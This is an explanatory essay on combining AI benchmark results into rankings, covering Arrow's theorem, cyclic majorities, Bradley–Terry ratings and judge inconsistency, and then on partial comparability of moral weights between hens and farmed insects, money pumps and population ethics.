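Epoch AI's separate indices for maths and software engineering can help compare an AI model's ability in each field with its general capability. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate capability using only the relevant benchmarks. An AI model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths as a typical AI model with a general score of 160. The indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at coding, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5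 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in both.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so the cybersecurity index adds 34 benchmarks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the cybersecurity index but not on the general one, so a security team that consulted only the general index would not find it.

Buyers also care about price and speed, which Ho and colleagues leave out of their capability values. Artificial Analysis reports cost separately, and Neon costs about 17% less per task than Carbon. If a buyer cares only about the overall index and cost, Neon dominates Carbon, so the buyer doesn't need to decide how much an index point is worth.

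## When benchmarks rank AI models differently

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to treat each one as a voter that ranks the AI models from best to worst. One model beats another if it ranks higher on most benchmarks. We don't need to estimate difficulties or slopes, or decide how much a point on one benchmark is worth on another. But as in the Condorcet paradox, model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

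| | Coding | Maths | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model C | 30 | 60 | 75 | 55 |

A beats B on coding and images, B beats C on coding and maths, and C beats A on maths and images.

Real AI models can form such circles too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. They treated each metric, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter that ranks the models on one subject. On the formal logic test, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. So by two metrics to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

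The last of these wins is not very impressive. GPT-3.5 was 0.08 seconds faster than GPT-4, and its answers were shorter by about a sixth of a character, but GPT-4 answered 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%. A majority vote doesn't account for the sizes of these gaps.

### Arrow's theorem

Other rules for combining rankings have problems as well. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them for people's preferences. For benchmarks, they are:

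- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a total ordering.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark ranks one model above another, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no benchmark whose rankings always prevail, whatever the others are.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how each benchmark ranks those two.

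Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five if there are at least three models.

The proof is short if we also assume that the rule treats all benchmarks alike and all models alike. In the example, each of the three comparisons is a two-to-one split. By independence, the rule can use only the split, so it must treat all three comparisons the same way. If the majority side always wins, the result is a circle, which runs in the other direction if the minority side always wins. The only other possibility is that every two-to-one split is a tie.

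Now suppose the benchmarks rank the models A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The benchmarks split two to one over A and B, and over B and C, so each pair ties. A and C must then tie too. But all three benchmarks rank A above C, so a tie violates weak Pareto. Arrow's own proof doesn't need to assume equal treatment.

Leaderboards often average each model's rank across benchmarks. This always produces a total ordering, but it violates independence, the condition that the order of two models should not depend on which other models are ranked. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed, GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 moved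 ahead in the overall ranking, although neither model had changed. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls ordinal, and not to averages of the scores. In the table, C beats A by 10 points on maths and 5 on images, but A leads by 60 on coding, so A has the higher average. Averaging always gives a total ordering, and the order of any two models depends only on their own scores.

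Averaging works only if points on different benchmarks are comparable. Suppose the coding benchmark had harder questions, and models A, B and C scored 15, 10 and 5 instead of 90, 60 and 30. The models' order on each benchmark would stay the same, but their averages would be 45 for A, about 43 for B and about 47 for C, putting C first. To defend either result, we need to know how many maths points a coding point is worth.

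Arrow used only rankings because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed and argued that a planner who ranks social policies may need comparable measurements of people's welfare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. For AI models, as for the two typists, a specific use can make the scores comparable, for example if a company knows how much each coding error and each maths error costs. A general claim about capability doesn't specify a use, so there are no such costs to compare.

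Arrow's theorem therefore shows that rankings alone do not contain enough information for a general rule that always finds a total ordering of AI models in an acceptable way. It does not rule out that such an ordering exists.

### Patterns of rankings that exclude circles

We can also avoid Arrow's result by dropping the first condition, since benchmarks do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns, each of which guarantees that majority comparisons are transitive, though the first two do so only when the number of metrics is odd.

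Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models in a line so that, on each metric, models rank lower the further they are from that metric's top model in either direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three bears choose how hot to make their porridge. One wants it as hot as possible, one as cold as possible, and the third prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Each bear's ranking has a single peak when the options are ordered cold, warm, hot. Warm porridge is nobody's last choice, and it wins. In a three-way circle, each option comes last for someone, so none can go in the middle of the line.

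Rankings of AI models may be single-peaked if the models differ mainly in size, with small models faster and large ones more accurate. On the MMLU subject of human aging, three models each came first on one metric, but the rankings were still single-peaked because GPT-4 was never last. GPT-4 also beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

Group separability means that we can divide any set of three or more models into two groups so that every metric ranks one whole group above the other, though the higher group may differ between metrics. For example, accuracy might rank all the large models above all the small ones, while speed does the reverse. Group separability is also likely when some models are worse than the rest on every metric.

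The strictest pattern is distance restriction, in which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. All the rankings are then identical except perhaps for the order of one pair of neighbours, so they can't form a circle. This pattern is plausible only when the metrics measure nearly the same thing.

The researchers used 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gives 3,486 combinations. Four of their six metrics were versions of accuracy that differ in how exactly an answer must match the correct one. The other two, running time and answer length, measured efficiency. The table shows how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects.

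| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | At least one efficiency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peakedness | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group separability | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance restriction | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

In 46.5% of combinations, at least one pattern held throughout. The patterns became less common as the number of models grew. With three metrics, for instance, 93% of the rankings of three models in a single subject were single-peaked, compared with 23% of the rankings of nine models.

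These figures depend somewhat on how the researchers broke ties. They put tied models in alphabetical order, so two metrics always agree on the order of any two models that tie on both metrics. When they broke ties at random instead, the three shares in the first column fell to 30.3%, 24.7% and 10.4%.

Majorities can be transitive even when none of the patterns holds. Across all combinations and subjects, 93.7% of the majority comparisons were transitive, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. Breaking ties at random hardly changed this. In 78% of the combinations, the comparisons were transitive in every subject.

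However, much of this consistency comes from counting accuracy more than once. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, majorities were transitive 99.9% of the time, because the accuracy metrics usually agree and outvote the third. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, majorities were transitive 80.8% of the time. A search through all the models, with a somewhat different list of metrics, also found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

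The researchers also compared seven older machine-learning systems on 80 datasets, using accuracy and two measures of computing time. Majorities of these three measures gave a consistent order on only 40 of the datasets, so the high figure for MMLU doesn't hold for every set of metrics.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Some leaderboards use direct contests between models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number and predicts the outcome of any contest from the difference. On the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, the formula is:

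*probability that X beats Y* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>Y</sub> − *R*<sub>X</sub>)/400))

Here *R*<sub>X</sub> and *R*<sub>Y</sub> are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and that this choice of scale doesn't affect the predictions or the order of the models. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. The curve has the same S-shape as in Epoch's formula, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

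The formula requires odds to multiply, which is a stronger condition than transitivity. If X beats Y by two to one and Y beats Z by three to one, X must beat Z by six to one. If X beats Z by only four to one, the models still have a consistent order, but no ratings fit the results exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general condition for an exact fit, which is equivalent to requiring that the odds around every circle of models multiply to one. Here, the odds of X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X multiply to 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5.

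The computer produces ratings even if the wins run in a circle, as with the three dice. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts that every contest is even. If X and Y meet three times as often as the other pairs, X gets a rating about 40 points above Y's, with Z halfway between. The formula then predicts that X will usually beat Z, although X loses 60% of their contests. If Y and Z met most often instead, Y would come first, because the order here depends entirely on how often each pair meets.

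Ratings can contradict head-to-head results even when those results have a consistent order. In an example based on Xing's, X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 88% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, Y wins 128 of its 200 contests and X wins only 120, so Y gets the higher rating even though X usually beats both Y and Z.

### How often language models form circles

AI models also judge other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers to a wide range of instructions. For a given set of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A) on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were circular on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair, and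 were strongly influenced by which answer came first.

These circles mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over instructions. Among 20 models, they found no circle in the overall win rates when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. Milder inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o drew with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Small differences like this can affect rankings on a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent the researchers used.

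Human votes show a similar pattern. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models and found that even the best-fitting ratings left 4.2% of the variation in the odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small. It can arise without a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because ratings also fit imperfectly when A's odds of beating C differ from the product of A's odds against B and B's odds against C. In another selection of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model, although the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four models under 45 ways of scoring a financial task and found no cycles.

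The largest test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), used 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the formula fails most clearly for closely related models. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as the formula predicts for a rating gap 37% larger. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, and methods that allow circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were barely better at predicting new votes.

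Bakshi and colleagues think this happens because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, while choosing between very different models is more a matter of taste. Similarly, the two clarinet careers are easier to compare with each other than with the law career. But the votes don't show that very different models are incomparable, because the same pattern would arise if every model had a definite level of quality and voters misjudged similar answers in more similar ways.

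An even split is ambiguous too. Voters might find the two models equally good, or half might strongly prefer one and half the other. Xing adds that one answer may be much better in a way voters rarely notice, for example because the other contains a subtle mistake. The formula gives the two models equal ratings in all three cases.

### Noise or several abilities

If a single ability determined all benchmark scores, as one-factor models assume, a more capable model would have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Any difference in how benchmarks rank the models would be noise and would disappear with enough questions. If two equally good models each answer about half of the questions correctly, chance typically produces a gap between them of about 3.5 percentage points on a 400-question test and about 0.7 points on a 10,000-question test. A reversal of four points could therefore easily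 be noise on the shorter test but not on the longer one.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how much their rankings by accuracy, time and length depended on the choice of questions by repeatedly drawing new samples from the MMLU questions and ranking the models again. Where the original ranking was transitive, the winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. So some of the disagreements lower in a ranking are probably noise.

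Some reversals in how models rank are too consistent to be due to chance. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six models answer each question 20 times. They ordered the models by their overall results on a benchmark, then looked for questions on which lower-ranked models did better by more than chance would explain. If there were no real reversals, the test would flag at most about 5% of questions. It flagged 4% to 8% of questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 48% to 58% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

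Even a reversal that is not noise may have a cause other than a second ability. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged questions and found that some had faulty content or scoring. A weaker model could also do better on a question because it saw that question in training. When models are ranked separately by accuracy and by speed, as in the formal logic example, a reversal may show only that the more accurate model is slower.

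On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the test flagged 4% and 9% of questions within two families of Qwen models, but 28% in a group that mixed models from different developers. Faulty questions alone don't obviously explain this difference, since all three groups answered questions from the same benchmark. One plausible explanation is that models in the same family differ mainly in overall ability, while models from different developers also have different strengths.

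Averaging can hide such differences. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a single component explains 67% of the variation in AI systems' scores on whole benchmarks but only 32% of the variation on individual tasks, and concludes that benchmark averages conceal independent dimensions. But averaging also removes noise, which would produce a gap in the same direction even if there were only one ability. Researchers could check by finding tasks on which a generally weaker system did better, then testing both systems on new tasks of the same kind. A lead due to noise would disappear, so if the weaker system kept its lead, that would be good evidence of a separate ability.

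## Comparing and choosing without a complete ranking

A charity that doesn't know how much an insect's pain matters relative to a hen's can still rank some projects. Suppose one project helps 120 hens and 900 insects, and another with the same cost helps 100 hens and 800 insects in the same way. The first helps more of both, so it does more good whatever the moral weights are, provided at least one kind of animal has some moral weight.

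Dominance settles few real choices, because a project that helps only hens never dominates one that helps only insects. To compare those two, the charity has to assume something about the relative moral weights of hens and insects, but it may not need an exact number.

### Conclusions that hold at every accepted weight

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed this idea for comparisons between people. Economists had mostly considered two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all.

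Suppose a tax change raises Ann's welfare by 3 units and lowers Ben's by 1, each measured on its own scale. If their welfare is fully comparable, we know how many of Ann's units one of Ben's is worth, so we can add up the gain and the loss. If it is not comparable at all, one of Ben's units could be worth any number of Ann's, so we can't tell whether total welfare rises.

Partial comparability lies between these extremes. Suppose one of Ben's units is worth somewhere between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. Ben's loss is then worth at most 2 of Ann's units, so the tax change raises total welfare. If Ben lost 2 units instead, his loss would be worth between 1 and 4 of Ann's, and total welfare could rise or fall. In general, one policy ranks at least as high as another if its total welfare is at least as high at every accepted rate.

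Sen's best-known example is the emperor Nero, who according to legend played music while Rome burned. We can be confident that the fire lowered the Romans' total welfare without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with other people's losses, because no reasonable way of comparing them would make one man's enjoyment outweigh so much suffering.

Narrowing the range of rates can settle more comparisons, but it can't reverse any, because every rate in the narrower range was already in the wider one. Narrowing it to a single rate gives a total ordering. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) reaches a similar nested series of partial orderings by a different procedure, which gives people more say over a choice the more strongly they feel about it.

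### Hens or farmed insects

Suppose a charity can fund either a project for hens or a project for black soldier flies, which farmers raise for animal feed. The projects cost the same, and each improves the welfare of the animals it helps by the same share of their welfare range. If a hen's welfare range is ten times a fly's, helping one hen is worth as much as helping ten flies.

Rethink Priorities' published medians give a ratio of about 26. The means in Fischer's later book, which puts black soldier flies at 0.073, give about 5. Suppose the charity accepts every ratio from 5 to 26. The table shows the insect project's value as a multiple of the hen project's.

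| Insects helped per hen | If the ratio is 5 | If the ratio is 26 | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | Hens |
| 10 | 2 | 0.38 | Unsettled |
| 40 | 8 | 1.5 | Insects |

The charity can choose using the range alone if the insect project helps fewer than 5 or more than 26 insects for every hen. If the project helps 10, the charity only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 10, not its exact value.

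The result depends on which ratios the charity accepts. If we pair the lowest figure in Rethink Priorities' 90% interval for chickens with the highest for flies, a fly's welfare range is about 100 times a chicken's, while the opposite pairing makes the fly's zero. A range that wide would give the charity almost no guidance, but it probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because a model that gives chickens a very low figure, such as the one based on neuron counts, also gives flies a very low figure. Researchers could help charities more by reporting a range for the ratio than a separate range for each species.

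Another approach is to average over the possible ratios. Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, describes expected value, an average of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, as a common basis for choosing between causes. To calculate it, the charity has to decide how likely each ratio is. Commenters on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* disagree about whether it can. One argues that, without a theory of how neurons produce welfare, we should give a reasonable probability to the view that simple animals feel about as intensely as complex ones. Another replies that ignorance may only justify suspending judgment. If the ratio has no true value, the charity also has no fact to assign probabilities to.

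### Two rules for unsettled choices

One option beats another if it is worth more at every accepted ratio. A lenient rule allows the charity to choose any option that no other option beats. A stricter rule allows only options that are best, or tied for best, at some accepted ratio.

The rules agree when there are two options but can disagree when there are three. Suppose the charity can help 100 hens, help 1,000 insects, or run a mixed project that helps 45 hens and 450 insects because running two programmes uses a tenth of the money. The table gives the value of each option, counting help for one insect as 1.

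| Option | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 insects | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45 hens and 450 insects | 675 | 900 | 1,620 |

The lenient rule allows the mixed project because neither of the other projects is better at every ratio. The mixed project is worth more than the hen project at a ratio of 5 and more than the insect project at a ratio of 26. The stricter rule excludes it because it is never the best option. The insect project is best below a ratio of 10, the hen project is best above 10, and both are better than the mixed project at exactly 10.

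If one of the accepted ratios is correct, a charity that chooses the mixed project is certain to do less good than it could have, which is a good argument for the stricter rule. But the mixed project always achieves at least 62% of the best option's value, while the hen project can achieve as little as 50% and the insect project as little as 38%. A cautious charity could reasonably care about these worst cases.

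The disagreement would disappear if the charity could split its money without extra costs. It could then help 50 hens and 500 insects, which beats the mixed project at every ratio.

Neither rule settles the choice between the hens and the insects. The charity could toss a coin, follow its donors' wishes or pick the project its staff know best, and none of these would imply that the chosen project does more good.

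### Trading down to something worse

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead a person to accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose a donor promises to help 101 hens on a charity's behalf, then offers to help 1,000 insects instead. The charity ranks neither option above the other, so it may accept. The donor then offers to switch to helping 100 hens, and the charity may accept for the same reason. It would then have one fewer hen helped than under the original promise.

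The donor could repeat this, offering one hen fewer each time, until only 39 hens were left. The charity would refuse to exchange 1,000 insects for 38 hens, because even at 26 insects per hen, those hens are worth only 988 insects.

Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual version the victim pays a small fee for some of the trades. A charity with a fixed ratio would be safe from it. At a ratio of 12, for example, it would refuse to give up the 101 hens. At a ratio of 8, it would accept the insects and then refuse to switch back.

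The argument is weaker here than against circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade. The charity is permitted but not required to make each trade, so it can avoid the loss by refusing one.

An agent can avoid trading its way to something worse than an option it gave up if it remembers what it has turned down and never chooses anything worse. For example, if it gave up 101 hens for some insects, it would then refuse to trade the insects for 100 hens but could accept 102.

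One drawback of this policy is that the charity's choices depend on options that no longer exist. Suppose two charities have identical views and are both helping 1,000 insects. One of them gave up the chance to help 101 hens to do so, and the other never had that option. If each is then offered the chance to help 100 hens instead, the first must refuse and the second may accept, although they face the same choice.

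The charity also has to keep records, and new staff have to respect choices that their predecessors made for no particular reason. The policy needs an exception too. If the insect project collapses and the charity can help either 100 hens or 20, it should obviously help the 100, even though both options are worse than helping 101 hens, which it once turned down.

Each refusal makes the charity behave more as if it had a complete ranking. After giving up 101 hens, it treats 1,000 insects as better than any smaller number of hens. The charity can follow this policy without believing that the insects matter more, though a critic could say that it might as well have picked a ratio at the start.

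Even if money pumps showed that a rational chooser must have complete preferences, they would not show that the things chosen have a total ordering. For example, a charity could settle on a ratio of 10 to avoid bad trades without learning anything about hens.

### Populations and incomparable lives

Incomparability can spread when we add up many lives. The simplest theory of how good a population is, the Total View, adds up everyone's welfare. It implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of wonderful lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

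Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* examines critical-set views, a family of theories that includes the Total View and several attempts to avoid this result. These views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. An extra life improves the population only if its welfare is above that level. Some versions use a range of critical levels and rank one population at least as high as another only if its total is at least as high at every level in the range.

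For example, suppose one population has one person with a welfare of 5, and another has three people with a welfare of 2 each. At a critical level of 0, the totals are 5 and 6, so the second population is better. At a critical level of 4, the totals are 1 and −6, so the first is better. If the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 4, the two populations are incomparable.

A single critical level gives a total ordering, but it makes tiny differences in welfare matter enormously. At a critical level of 4, one life at 4.01 is better than any number of lives at 3.99. Thornley points out that the lives at both levels could be long and turbulent, differing only by the pain of a hangnail.

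A range of levels avoids this but creates a problem that Broome noticed. Suppose one person has a welfare of 20. We reduce it to 19 and add a second person at 2, which is inside the critical range. At a critical level of 4, the total falls from 16 to 13, but at a level of 0 it rises from 20 to 21. Because the total does not fall at both levels, the change does not count as worse, even though one person lost welfare and the added life is supposed to be neutral.

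Adding enough people at 2 can prevent any loss from making the population worse. If the first person's welfare fell from 20 to −100 and we added 61 people at 2, the total at a critical level of 0 would rise from 20 to 22, so the new population would not be worse. Broome and Thornley find this troubling, while some other philosophers accept it.

Thornley also objects that critical-set views give each life a single number for welfare, which makes any two lives comparable. Using a range of critical levels doesn't change this, because each level is subtracted from both lives and leaves their order the same. But a turbulent life full of joy and misery may be neither better nor worse than a drab one with only muzak and potatoes, and this might still be true if the drab life were slightly improved by adding ketchup.

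Thornley's alternative keeps happiness and suffering separate and allows a range of exchange rates between them. Suppose the weight on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering scores 1 at the lowest weight and 2 at the highest. A life with 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering scores 0.4 and 3.6 at those weights. The two lives are incomparable because neither scores higher at every weight, but a life with more happiness and no more suffering than another is always better.

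This view limits how far incomparability spreads. A life with no happiness and no suffering scores zero at every weight, so adding such lives never changes how a population ranks. On a critical-range view, adding enough such lives, or lives with only a little happiness or only a little suffering, can make a wonderful population no better than an awful one.

On Thornley's view, turbulent lives can still neutralise suffering. Suppose one population has a single life with 20 units of happiness, and a second has one life with 20 units of suffering and 21 lives that each have 5 units of both. At a weight of 0.6, the first population scores 12 and the second scores 13, so the first is not better. Thornley thinks it is right that only lives containing some happiness can neutralise suffering, but those who dislike this kind of neutralising will still find the example hard to accept. Thornley's view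 also still implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion for lives that contain a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering.

The charity could face the same problem. If a farmed insect's life is slightly good under some accepted weights and slightly bad under others, a project that creates or prevents billions of such lives may be incomparable with almost anything else the charity could do.

### The practical case for a single number

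Budgets and emergencies force choices even when the options have no ranking. A hospital with one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it has to give it to one of them. A scoring system that the hospital fixed in advance makes the decision quick and leaves less room for favouritism. A lottery would have the same benefits, but staff would still have to decide which patients to include.

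A single number also makes separate decisions consistent. Suppose one team at the charity uses a ratio of 6 and gives up helping 10 hens to help 70 more insects. Another team uses a ratio of 20 and gives up helping 150 insects to help 8 more hens. Both ratios are in the accepted range, and each decision is an improvement at the team's own ratio. Together, though, the charity helps 2 fewer hens and 80 fewer insects. No single ratio would have justified both decisions.

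Leaving a number out can also distort a decision. *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* reports that UK Treasury guidance values a year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, and warns about appraisals that count greenhouse gas emissions but not animal welfare. Replacing beef with chicken, for instance, usually lowers emissions but requires many more animals. If only the emissions have a price, the switch looks better than it should because the chickens' suffering is valued at zero.

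Rethink Priorities relied on similar reasoning when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. The fund divides donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophe prevention, using a model that values everything relative to a year of human life. Rethink Priorities argues that donors who avoid explicit weights still use implicit ones, which nobody can check.

The model keeps a profile of each charitable fund's effects for as long as possible, estimating them in separate units, such as years of human life saved and years of suffering that chickens avoid, for six time periods and eight attitudes to risk. It applies moral weights only afterwards, so anyone who rejects the weights can replace them and keep the rest. The model then scores the funds under several worldviews, divides the budget by nine different methods and averages the results, giving more weight to the methods that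 Rethink Priorities finds more credible. The average may be a budget that none of the nine methods recommends, much like the mixed project for hens and insects.

A commenter on the announcement objected that such a model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, so the researchers' backgrounds could bias the result. Rethink Priorities replied that critics can point to specific assumptions because it has published them. That is an advantage over an unexplained judgment, but someone who sees only the final budget can't tell which parts would stay the same under a reasonable change in the weights.

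A charity can get most of the benefits of both approaches by reporting the separate effects, the accepted range of weights and whether the choice changes within that range. In the earlier table, the charity doesn't need a single ratio if the insect project helps 3 or 40 insects per hen. If the project helps 10 insects per hen, the charity can pick a ratio, use it in every similar decision and disclose that the ratio was its own choice.

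### Recording a decision or a fact

A council chooses a speed limit rather than measuring it, so a road sign that reads 50 can't be inaccurate in the way a speedometer that reads 50 can. The limit can still be a bad one, for example if it causes accidents, and the council can change it without finding that the old number was false.

The Treasury's £70,000 is closer to the speed limit. The government can base it partly on evidence about what people would pay for better health, but it also has to decide to use that evidence and to value everyone's healthy years equally. A patient's total on the Glasgow Coma Scale is closer to the speedometer when read as a record of three responses, but if a doctor uses it to decide who gets a bed, someone has to choose the cut-off.

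Many numbers, including moral weights, combine evidence with judgment. Moral weights use evidence about animals, but someone also has to choose how much each model counts. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool helps people divide resources between competing moral views. Rethink Priorities describes the tool's welfare ranges as contentious assumptions and invites users to try others.

A number that records a decision should still be consistent with the facts. If the evidence rules out every ratio above 26, the charity can't choose 100 just because it prefers hens. It also shouldn't later cite its chosen ratio as evidence of how intensely hens feel. Within the range the evidence leaves open, one charity could use a ratio of 10 and another 20 without disagreeing on any fact about hens or insects.
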